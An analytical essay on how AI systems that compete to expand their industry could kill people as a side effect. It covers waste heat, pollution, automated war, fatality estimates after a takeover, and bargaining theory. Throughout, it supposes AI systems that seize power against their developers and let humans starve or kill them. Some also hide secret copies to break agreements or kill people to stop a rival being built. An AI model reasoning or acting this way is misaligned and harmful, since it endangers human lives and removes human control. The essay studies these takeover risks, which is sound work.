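Nine doublings of the world's energy use would add about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4, and climate scientists expect that to bring about 3°C of warming. If the climate responded in proportion, nine doublings of energy use would bring about 15°C. The true warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Temperatures would rise little during the first six doublings, then catastrophically over the next six. Crops would fail across much of the world long before the heat impaired machines,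 which can work in air hot enough to kill people.

Murphy uses a growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to the historical rate and multiplies energy use by ten each century. At that rate, nine doublings would take about 270 years, and the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, set a limit of 7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, counting both greenhouse gases and waste heat. They find that economic growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that limit within a few centuries at best, even if fusion replaced other energy sources on a massive scale.

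Murphy extrapolates to show that such growth is absurd. He expects energy use to level off or decline, because its past growth came from a rising population and a one-time store of fossil fuels. Those are good reasons to expect a human economy to slow down, but they apply less to an economy of robots that build more robots and run on fusion, if anyone manages to build one.

Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to make us reach the limits sooner. They report that AI's electricity demand has grown by 15 per cent a year over the past five years, and they apply that rate to all human energy use, which would then double nine times in about 42 years. But their figures for AI are based on data centres, which use about a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's energy. Data centres' energy use would have to double almost nine times to match today's total, so if it grew by 15 per cent a year, the nine doublings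 of total use in the table would take about eighty years. Five years of growth is also a weak basis for an eighty-year forecast.

An AI system that moved its power stations into space early could keep growing without heating the Earth, because heat released in orbit need not reach the planet. Almost all the energy a growing industry could want is also in space, since the Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the sun's output. But the system would first need rockets and factories on the ground, and a rival that spent the same years building cheaper power stations on Earth might overtake it.

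Industry in space could also harm people on Earth. Power beamed down to the surface adds heat, as fusion does. Solar collectors in the wrong orbits would shade the planet. By the same formula, blocking a tenth of its sunlight would cool it by nearly 7°C.

### Pollution

Industrial gases could heat the planet much sooner than waste heat could. Some of them trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. People make more than a few hundred million tonnes of plastic each year, and Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this mass of such gases would leave humans nowhere on Earth to live.

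Vermeer considers deliberate release, but leaks could add up to the same amount. Electricity companies insulate high-voltage equipment with sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most powerful greenhouse gases, and about 9,000 tonnes of it escape each year. If a much larger machine industry leaked a thousand times as much, that amount, 300 million tonnes, would accumulate in about 33 years. Engineers have switched to other insulators where regulators demanded it, but machines competing on price would have no reason to do so unless someone penalised the leaks.

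### War between machines

AI systems competing for the same land or fuel might fight over it if they can't reach an agreement. Truthdig's *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI* describes how such a war could begin between countries. The United States, Russia and China are all building networks that gather data from sensors and recommend or issue orders to fire. In a 2020 test in Arizona, the US Army reportedly went from tracking a simulated enemy to firing artillery within 20 seconds. In the essay's scenario, ships and aircraft clash near Taiwan, the American system orders the bombardment of bases in China, and after the reprisals it decides to use tactical nuclear weapons.

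Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security compares this danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push the stock market down 10 per cent. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but a missile strike can't be reversed.

The Truthdig scenario is quite different from a struggle between AI systems for resources, because governments own the systems, a human quarrel starts the war, and each side's machines fight for their country. Nuclear attacks on cities also kill people on purpose. Deaths are more clearly collateral if machines attack each other's power stations, ports and chip factories. People depend on the same grid, so their water pumps and hospitals stop too, and thirst, hunger and disease may kill many more people than the explosions.

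Critch and Tsimerman describe a version that would be harder to stop. Nations automate mining, manufacturing and defence until they hardly need to trade with one another. To look tough, leaders program "red lines" directly into fleets of drones, and one border violation sets off a chain of automatic counterattacks. The machines keep fighting even as a country's people die out. Exhausted armies and angry civilians have helped end many human wars, but drones built in factories without workers don't depend on soldiers or civilians.

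Today's nuclear arsenals probably couldn't kill everyone. Vermeer estimates that if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, partly because there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. A much larger industry could build more warheads. If arsenals grew in step with energy use, nine doublings would bring the number of warheads to about six million.

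### What people have done to other species

People have already driven other species to extinction without meaning to. Farmers who drain a marsh usually want the land for a field, and killing the frogs is a side effect. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that about a million species were at risk of extinction, and found that changes in land use had done more damage to life on land than anything else. More than a third of the world's land surface is now used for crops or livestock.

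The same assessment counted at least 680 vertebrate species lost since 1500, about 1 per cent of those known, many of them to hunting and introduced predators. So taking habitat has endangered far more species than it has yet eliminated. Species that live in a single valley or on one island are the most vulnerable, while rats and pigeons thrive. People resemble rats in this respect, since they live on every continent and eat almost anything. They can also plan ahead, store food and fight for their land.

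Machines that run on electricity would not need pollinators, clean rivers or a stable climate, so they would lack the selfish reasons people have to leave some of nature alone.

### The RAND study

Vermeer's team at RAND tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and the release of powerful greenhouse gases. They concluded that nuclear war would not cause extinction, that a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, and that the gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI system would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and be able to keep running without humans.

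That would rule out extinction through collateral damage if it held for every way AI could kill humanity, but the report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, covers only "the three scenarios examined in this study". The slow growth of machine industry isn't one of them. The report's case against accidental heating also depends on people who would intervene if they noticed the gas being released, so that releasing enough would take a deliberate effort to hide it from them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people can see exactly what is happening but have no power to stop it.

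*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, criticises RAND's choice of scenarios. It argues that seizing control takes far less killing than extinction does. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The reply adds that once people have lost control, an AI system that aimed to kill them all could use any method and take any amount of time. The lack of a time limit matters even if no system aims to kill anyone, because an industry that nobody can restrain could cover the last farmland even if that took centuries.

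### Machines that still need people

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI system that killed everyone would doom itself, because AI systems currently depend on human labour. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a worldwide supply chain, much of which depends on skills that engineers learn on the job and never write down. An AI system could practise all this first, but people would notice it making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

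A reader of the post objected that it overstates the difficulties because it doesn't seriously consider how an AI system might get around them. For example, a system could stockpile spare processors to give itself some years to learn the rest.

The argument concerns a single system that decides to kill everyone at once, and it applies differently to competing industries. An industry that needs technicians has a reason to feed them and their families, but no reason to feed anyone else. If machine industry depended on ten million workers, it could keep them alive while billions starved. Dependence would then prevent extinction but not mass death, and this protection would weaken as robots learned more trades.

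Competing companies would also have no need to hide their automation. A company that automated its chip factory would announce it to investors, and rivals would hurry to do the same. People would get the warning that AI Impacts expects, but they might welcome the automation as a rise in productivity. An AI system's dependence on people might not restrain it in a war, because each side could wreck the grid that both needed while trying to stop the other.

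### Who would survive

About 8 billion people are alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000. Five thousand people could feed themselves from 10 square kilometres at the present average of a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. That is less than a millionth of the world's cropland. Machine industry could therefore starve billions of people while some survived in a mountain valley or on a remote island. Even in the story by Critch and Tsimerman, who count the death of almost all humans as omnicide, only most of the remaining people die.

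The RAND report warns, however, that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points to past cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. A few thousand farmers on one island could die in a single drought or volcanic eruption that would barely affect today's world population.

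Changes to the whole atmosphere are more dangerous to survivors than the loss of farmland, because people can't escape them by moving to a remote valley. Even so, the Antarctic plateau averages about −50°C, so a uniform rise of 35°C, the figure for twelve doublings of carbon dioxide, would leave it well below freezing. People there would have to grow food indoors and supply their own power. They could survive only while the air stayed breathable and no machine industry needed the site.

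## What it costs an AI system to spare humans

People need very little compared with what AI systems might eventually own, so systems that cared even slightly about people might keep them alive. This is probably the best reply to the claim that AI systems would starve or poison everyone as collateral damage.

### Why sparing people looks cheap

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a takeover in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. If these systems had no reason at all to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources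 the systems could eventually use.

The fraction is so small because he compares the loss with everything that spacecraft could ever reach. The universe is expanding, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast to reach. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) puts that distance at about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light years. It shrinks by roughly one light year for every year that launch is delayed. A year's delay therefore loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, and a month's delay about one part in 65 billion.

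Paul Christiano gives similar figures in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guesses that an AI system could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it by something like a month. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. He says people would spend far more than that on all sorts of causes, including treating fictional characters well. When the gain is so small, even a tiny preference about whether humans live or die matters more than the resources.

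Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what an AI system would do if it were completely indifferent to people. It could burn living things for fuel. It could also surround the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. It could do both, because an indifferent system takes any energy that is worth more than the effort of collecting it. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, because they had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival.

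Greenblatt and Christiano don't dispute that a truly indifferent system would be deadly, but they doubt that indifference is so likely. Soares thinks that making an AI system care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values. Christiano thinks that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Greenblatt adds that others, such as alien civilisations that the AI systems meet later, might pay for human survival. Soares finds it plausible that an AI system would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but most people would hardly call that surviving.

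However, an AI system wouldn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so took little energy, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, about 4 per cent of the energy humanity uses now. An AI system would leave them that much only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with the power. Similarly, most people don't keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, though they easily could.

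Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares the Earth's share of the sun's light to about $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI system likewise won't spare the Earth its sunlight just because it could. But almost anyone would pay $77 to avoid killing a stranger, so the comparison works only if the AI system sees killing people as no worse than not giving them a gift.

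Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²², so even the tiny fraction lost to a month's delay would be about 150 billion stars. A system that valued humanity only as much as a million stars would let everyone die to avoid the delay. Greenblatt's reply instead requires a system willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has. He finds this willingness natural, since most people wouldn't kill a planet full of aliens to gain a galaxy. But he accepts that a system caring only about how matter ended up arranged would not share that reluctance.

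Greenblatt also lists cases in which slight concern for humans would fail to protect them. An impatient system might refuse to wait. If it valued everything 5 per cent less for each year of delay, waiting one month would lose it about 0.4 per cent of all it hoped for, which is about four million times as much as a billionth of that total. Another system might care slightly but never act on it, as human organisations tend to neglect small goals that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work. Or several AI systems might be racing to build industry and be unable to coordinate, so that any system that spared people would lose a substantial part of its resources.

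The race is the case that matters most for the Darwinian argument. If sparing people took only a billionth of a system's resources, natural selection would barely act against it. Ruthless systems that left one-billionth more copies per generation would need about 4.6 billion generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. But competitors in a race have to keep up with one another now, when they hold far less than the reachable universe, so sparing people would take a larger share of their resources.

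### A month's delay in a race

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The systems gain almost nothing in the long run if they all expand a few days sooner, but one that does so alone may end up with a much larger share.

Suppose two AI-run industries are the same size, and both double in a time d. One of them pauses for a time t to keep people alive. When it starts growing again, its size as a fraction of its rival's is:

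s = 2^(−t/d)

| Length of pause | Industry doubles every two years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| One month | 97% | 94% | 50% |
| One year | 71% | 50% | 0.02% |

A one-month delay can therefore be minor or disastrous, depending on how fast industry grows. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how long industrial output would take to double, using US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that the economy invests its output in growth. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

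Binder assumes no new technology, so the true doubling time could be shorter. The first few doublings would be slower, because today's economy has very few robots. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A doubling time of one month would need far better machines than those the tables describe. On Binder's numbers, a competitor that pauses for a month ends up only 3 to 6 per cent smaller than its rival.

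A company with 94 per cent of its rival's factories can usually stay in business, and the ratio stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate. The same gap can matter much more in a war. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, describes two equally good forces in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If they fight to the end, the larger force has √(A² − B²) units left, where A is its starting size and B is the smaller force's. In this model, a force of 100 would wipe out a force of 94 and still have about 34 units. Luck and good defences often matter more than a gap of 6 per cent, but an AI system that expected a war would have a reason to worry about even a short pause.

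The gap could also matter in a race for unclaimed territory. Sandberg finds that when two groups have the same technology and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can claim everything. It copies its rival's launches and uses its extra energy to make the spacecraft faster. But he finds that over a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. A competitor that lost a month saving people might make up the time with a slightly better engine.

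All this assumes that the competitors stay roughly equal. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage quickly. With no rivals, that system could wait a month without falling behind, and people's lives would depend on whether it cared about them at all.

### Pauses, upkeep and slower growth

A pause happens once, but a rule against harmful methods applies every year. Binder estimates that an automated economy that refused to burn fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. Suppose one industry followed this rule and doubled every two years, while its rival doubled every year. After ten years it would be one thirty-second of its rival's size, and after twenty years about one-thousandth. In general, if the rival doubles in time d₁ and the restrained industry in a longer time d₂, their relative size after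 a time T is:

s = 2^(−T(1/d₁ − 1/d₂))

This fraction approaches zero if the race goes on long enough, no matter how small the difference in growth is. Generosity can have the same effect. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. After ten years it would be one-sixteenth the size of a rival that reinvested everything and doubled every year.

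Keeping people alive doesn't have to slow growth forever, because the number of people doesn't double every year. Suppose their upkeep takes a fixed amount C each year from an industry of size K, which would otherwise grow at a rate g:

dK/dt = gK − C

If the industry starts at size K₀, the ratio of its size to an unburdened rival's approaches 1 − C/(gK₀), where C/(gK₀) is the share of its initial investment that goes to people's upkeep instead. If that share is 5 per cent, the industry ends up at 95 per cent of its rival's size. When industry doubles every year, this is the same loss as a single pause of 27 days. If upkeep takes all of that investment, the industry never grows.

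The loss therefore depends mostly on how large the industry is when it starts supporting humans. Suppose that keeping a person alive once the farms were gone took 10 kilowatts, about what the average American uses now for all purposes. Supporting everyone would take 80 trillion watts, four times the energy humanity uses today. An industry of today's size couldn't supply that even if it did nothing else. After it had doubled in size ten times, supporting everyone would take only 0.4 per cent of its energy.

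Greenblatt's figure of one billionth is the share of resources needed to keep people alive, but it counts resources that AI systems don't have yet. Early in a race, keeping people alive could take a large share of the resources available. The danger is greatest then, because people might already have died by the time a system that waited could keep them alive with a small share.

The work required by some of the most important restraints also grows with industrial output. An AI system that promises not to poison the air has to clean up after every new factory, so the cleanup doubles when its output doubles. Such a system might easily have enough resources to feed people and still fall behind its competitors because of the cleanup.

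### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models what an open-ended race to colonise space selects for. The paper doesn't discuss competition between AI systems, but its reasoning applies to any competitors that can spread. In the model, small craft called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. The colonists differ in what they value and are free to act on it.

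After enough time, the colonists at the leading edge are those with the highest average speed that they can sustain. They behave as if they were solving this problem:

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Here x is the distance from one generation of colonies to the next, T is the time it takes, and G is the average number of new colonies each colony founds at the edge. If G were 2, some colonists could use part of their surplus to travel faster and still found more than one colony each. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This repeats until no surplus is left and, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

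Keeping people alive would use up some of this surplus. Colonists who kept people alive would have to travel more slowly or die out at the frontier, even if they considered it the most important thing they did.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. The colonists ignore resources that can't support rapid growth, so a world with little they could use might survive untouched. Earth would be worse off because colonization would start here. Hanson also finds that colonists with these values wouldn't leave the solar system until growth there had slowed, which suggests they would use its best opportunities first.

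His result depends on selection over many generations of colonists. Sandberg points out that spacecraft could travel directly to distant galaxies, which would mean few generations and much less selection. He calculates that even very fast expansion would use only a small part of the resources it made available, so he doesn't think settling space must waste most of them. But he warns that competitors can't enforce agreements once they are far apart, and that they could waste a lot if they hadn't agreed on good rules beforehand.

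Hanson (2008) writes that how greedily our descendants treat their surroundings will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The 1998 model describes what happens if they don't coordinate.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Conditional on a takeover, Greenblatt guesses that there is about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and that, on average, about half of all people would die. He starts with deaths from industrial expansion:

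1. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive.
2. He gives a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation isn't enough, because of a race, impatience or irrationality. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that it exists and is enough.
3. He gives a 30 per cent chance of much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources. This would usually be enough even in the difficult cases, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15.
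4. He allows for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

He then adds about 4 percentage points for AI systems that actively want to kill people and about 5 for extinction during the takeover itself, for example because killing everyone makes victory more certain. The total is 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

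The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are not based on data. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these estimates put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 33 per cent. He later said that these figures were too high.

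Greenblatt doesn't separately estimate the probability of extinction through Darwinian competition. The race is only one of the reasons for the 20 per cent in the second step. If an uncoordinated race were likely enough to raise that 20 per cent to 60, the chance that slight motivation to spare humans exists and is enough would fall from 68 to 34 per cent.

His definition of takeover also excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by paying people and largely keeping their agreements. His estimate may therefore not cover Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which robots earn wages and buy up the economy before people starve.

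Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50 per cent. He thinks indifferent AI systems could kill people just for their resources, but considers this less likely than deaths from conflict, a violent takeover, or AI systems with other goals that happen to be incompatible with human survival.

Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects outcomes to cluster at the extremes, with either few deaths or extinction. Levin argues that people would fight back if machines were boiling the oceans, and either they would win early or the AI system would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage while they work, but once they fail, deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, where usually nobody dies and crashes that kill about half the passengers are rare.

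Levin, also relying on judgement, gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent.

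Deaths in such a fight wouldn't be collateral. Resistance would also mean that sparing people took more resources, because an AI system would have to guard against them as well as feed them. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them well enough to stop them from building another superintelligence. A commenter on his post replies that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies use.

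Levin's argument works best for a sudden catastrophe that everyone can see. A slow industrial expansion can raise land and food prices for decades, and people who own shares in the machine industry may not want to fight it. Famines usually kill the poorest people first and leave many others alive, so such an expansion could well kill billions without causing extinction.

### Shelters and shared costs

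An AI system could keep people alive without preserving the Earth as they know it. Greenblatt suggests it might boil the oceans while people lived in shelters. Another option would be to scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, which would take perhaps a trillionth of the system's eventual resources. He counts being scanned and run this way as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it even after thinking it over.

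In discussion of his notes, Greenblatt suggested that a system could expand at full speed until it could build shelters easily, pause while it moved people in, and then carry on. He thinks the pause would probably be shorter than a month. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the system by less than three years, and probably by less than one. If industry doubled every year, a one-month delay would leave a system at 94 per cent of its rival's size, a one-year delay at 50 per cent and a three-year delay at 12.5 per cent. Using shelters instead of leaving the Earth intact could therefore determine whether a system that spares humans stays competitive.

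To move everyone into the shelters within a month, about 270 million people would have to enter them each day, roughly twenty times as many as airlines carry now. The AI system would need to have the vehicles, food and buildings ready, and people would have to agree to go.

Preventing extinction would take far fewer resources than saving everyone. At 10 kilowatts each, ten thousand people would need 100 megawatts, about the output of one small power station. Even a minor competitor might manage that. If each of a hundred competitors had an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to keep those people alive, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 38,000. But systems descended from the same few models wouldn't be independent, and they might all lack concern for humans. A shelter would also last only while its owner could defend it from rivals that wanted the site.

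Competitors could also share the resources needed to spare humans. Suppose ten industries are the same size, and keeping everyone alive would take 5 per cent of the total they can invest. If one industry supplied all of it, it would give up half its investment and end up half the size of its rivals. If all ten contributed equally, each would give up 5 per cent and none would fall behind. Similarly, a month's pause would not change any competitor's relative position if all of them stopped for the same month. But each competitor could still gain an advantage by not contributing while the others did.

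## Whether AI systems would stop competing

The number of people killed by competition between AI systems would depend partly on how long the competition lasted. If machine industry ran on solar farms and doubled every year from today's energy use, the farms would cover most of the land on Earth after six years. If the rivals stopped expanding in the third year, people might still have enough farmland, but stopping in the tenth would be too late. The competition could end because the rivals reach an agreement, one of them wins, or an authority over all of them sets limits.

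### Why a bargain usually beats a war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. They could avoid that loss by agreeing on a settlement beforehand, so the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states ever fight.

In his example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any division that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability p, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies:

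p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Here c_A and c_B are the losses each side expects from the war, as fractions of what is at stake. The more destructive the war, the more settlements both sides prefer to it.

This result assumes that the sides can divide the stakes, and that neither prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain. Land and electricity are easy to divide. Stakes that are harder to divide can often still be shared, and Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But an AI system might prefer the gamble. If it valued half of the reachable universe at only a tenth as much as the whole, a 50% chance of winning everything would be worth five times as much to it as getting half for certain.

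A more serious limitation is that the two sides would bargain to avoid losses to themselves, such as the power stations and factories that a war would destroy. Covering farmland with solar panels destroys something that people need and the systems don't, so two rivals could peacefully divide the world's farmland between them and both gain. They might agree to limit waste heat, since computers need cooling too, but they would have no reason of their own to set the limit low enough for crops.

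### Hidden strength and bluffing

If each player in the $100 example is certain of winning, each expects to net $80 from a war, and no division gives both that much. Rational players could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't talk Russia out of its confidence. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

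In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's framework to a conflict between AI systems and humanity, and expects disagreements about strength to be especially common in such a conflict. No such war has ever happened, benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, and people may refuse to believe that their machines could beat them.

Some of these difficulties would be smaller in wars between AI systems, which Goldstein isn't writing about. Rival systems would be vulnerable to similar weapons and could act at similar speeds, and two systems descended from the same model might draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

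Two AI systems might also be able to prove their strength to each other without revealing their plans. Each could give its code and plans to a third program that both had checked. The program would simulate the war, report the odds and delete everything else. Russia could have learned this way that it might lose, without learning how. But the simulation would be only as accurate as the information the program received. The program could check the code it was given, but not whether a system had hidden another copy of itself or a drone factory.

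### Power shifts and promises

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose system A is growing faster than system B. A could promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but once it is stronger, nothing holds it to the promise. B may therefore prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model, B attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning this year and p₂ is its chance from next year on. B values income a year away at a fraction δ of income today, and c_B is B's loss from a war, measured in years of the whole disputed income.

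Suppose the odds are even now, δ is 0.9, and B would lose the equivalent of two years' income in a war. B then attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise above 58 per cent, even if A offers B all of this year's income to keep the peace. Two industries that start out equal in size could reach that point within a year. If A doubled every year and B every two years, A would have 59 per cent of their combined size after one year and 85 per cent after five, and its chance of winning might rise in step with its share.

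Fearon explains that a declining state might attack a rising rival even if it was sure the rival would never attack first, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Goldstein thinks AI systems could cause especially dangerous shifts in power because their abilities may jump suddenly, and he compares the problem to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A sudden improvement in one AI system would alarm its AI rivals for the same reason.

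Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Armies mostly lack this option, but AI systems have it because software can be copied. If A grows faster because it has a better design, it can give B a copy and still use the design itself. A loses its lead but keeps its factories. This wouldn't work if A's advantage came from a rich ore deposit.

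Handing over territory can also make the problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. An AI system might refuse to give up a chip factory for the same reason, even if it would lose much more in a war than the factory is worth.

AI systems might also be able to make promises that states can't. Two of them could design a successor together, program it to respect the terms of their agreement, and transfer their factories to it a few at a time while each watched the other. But the agreement would have to bind every copy of each system, because a system that kept one secret, unbound copy could break the agreement at any time.

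The possibility of a surprise attack also makes promises of peace hard to trust. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't make them trustworthy, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. An AI system with copies in a hundred places would be harder to destroy in one attack and could punish a betrayal. But if all the copies depended on a few power stations, a rival could prevent retaliation by attacking those stations.

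An agreement to limit growth would need regular inspections. Suppose one industry secretly doubled in size every year while the others stayed the same. Inspectors who came every month could catch it when it was about 6 per cent larger than the others, but inspectors who came once a year might find it twice as large. Solar farms are visible from space, so a limit on land would be easier to enforce than a limit on computing.

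Selection would also affect whether the agreement held. Signatories that found loopholes would leave more successors than those that respected its purpose, and a system built after the signing might not consider itself bound. If nine out of ten industries kept the agreement, the tenth could come to dominate.

### Limits on a war

Rivals that went to war might still limit the fighting. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often stop at conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. These limits work best when they protect something both sides have. For example, an army may spare enemy cities partly because its own cities could be attacked too.

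Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no civilians or cities, which would make it hard for them to agree with people on what not to attack. AI systems at war with one another would have plenty in common to protect, so they might agree not to attack data centres or chip factories. This would help people only by accident, for example if a protected data centre stood in the middle of a city.

### Whether a bargain would include people

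Each side's share of a bargain depends on what it could get by fighting. Suppose AI systems were certain to defeat humanity, but the war would destroy 2 per cent of what they stood to win. By Fearon's formula, they would prefer any settlement that left people less than 2 per cent to war. A share that small could be enough to live on, since an industry a thousand times the size of today's could keep everyone alive with 0.4 per cent of its energy.

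People who expected to starve would have little to lose by fighting, so AI systems would have good reason to take the threat seriously. But the damage people could do would probably shrink every year as the systems improved their defences, and if the systems expanded slowly, people might never fight back.

Bargaining theory would stop being useful if AI systems became dramatically stronger than humans. Goldstein deliberately leaves out such systems, because people who step on anthills don't bargain with the ants. A reader of the forum version, also titled *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubted that AI would be open to negotiation and compared it to a hurricane or an asteroid. Another reader objected that neither humans nor AI systems were likely to form a single party.

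Divisions among AI systems could help people. If two blocs each had 49 per cent of the world's weapons and people had the other 2 per cent, either bloc could gain a majority by recruiting people, and it might treat them well in return. Once the blocs made peace, they would no longer need human allies. People might therefore be safer during a standoff between AI systems than after a treaty, as long as the standoff didn't turn into a war.

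AI systems could also protect people in order to uphold a general rule. A system that expects newer systems to surpass it has a reason to support a rule that the strong must not dispossess the weak. People could benefit from such a rule, but the systems could just as easily write it to protect only one another.

### Victory by one system

Competition also ends if one system gains a lead that no rival can overcome. The winner could then spare people without falling behind, so their survival would depend on its values.

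Suppose ten systems are competing and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of caring about people. If one of them wins for reasons unrelated to its values, the chance that the winner cares is 30 per cent. If all ten keep competing, the chance that at least one cares is 97 per cent, but it may be too weak to protect anyone.

The length of the contest matters too. A quick victory would give selection little time to act, so the winner would have more or less the values its developers had given it, intentionally or not. After a long contest, the winner would probably come from a lineage that had given up a great deal for growth. It might still have kind values that it had put off acting on during the contest, but people might not have survived to benefit from them.

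Even if one AI system defeated all the others, selection might continue among its own parts, because a system that ran the world's industry would probably need many copies and subsystems. Hendrycks points out that the parts of organisms, companies and governments often have conflicting goals. Bacteria in the gut help people digest food, but when antibiotics kill some kinds, others can multiply out of control and cause illness. The winning system would have to stop any of its parts from spreading at the expense of the rest.

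### Bostrom's singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how evolution might gradually eliminate everything that people value. Beings that worked all the time and had no interest in music, humour or love could outcompete beings that had such interests. Even consciousness might disappear if unconscious systems were more productive. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

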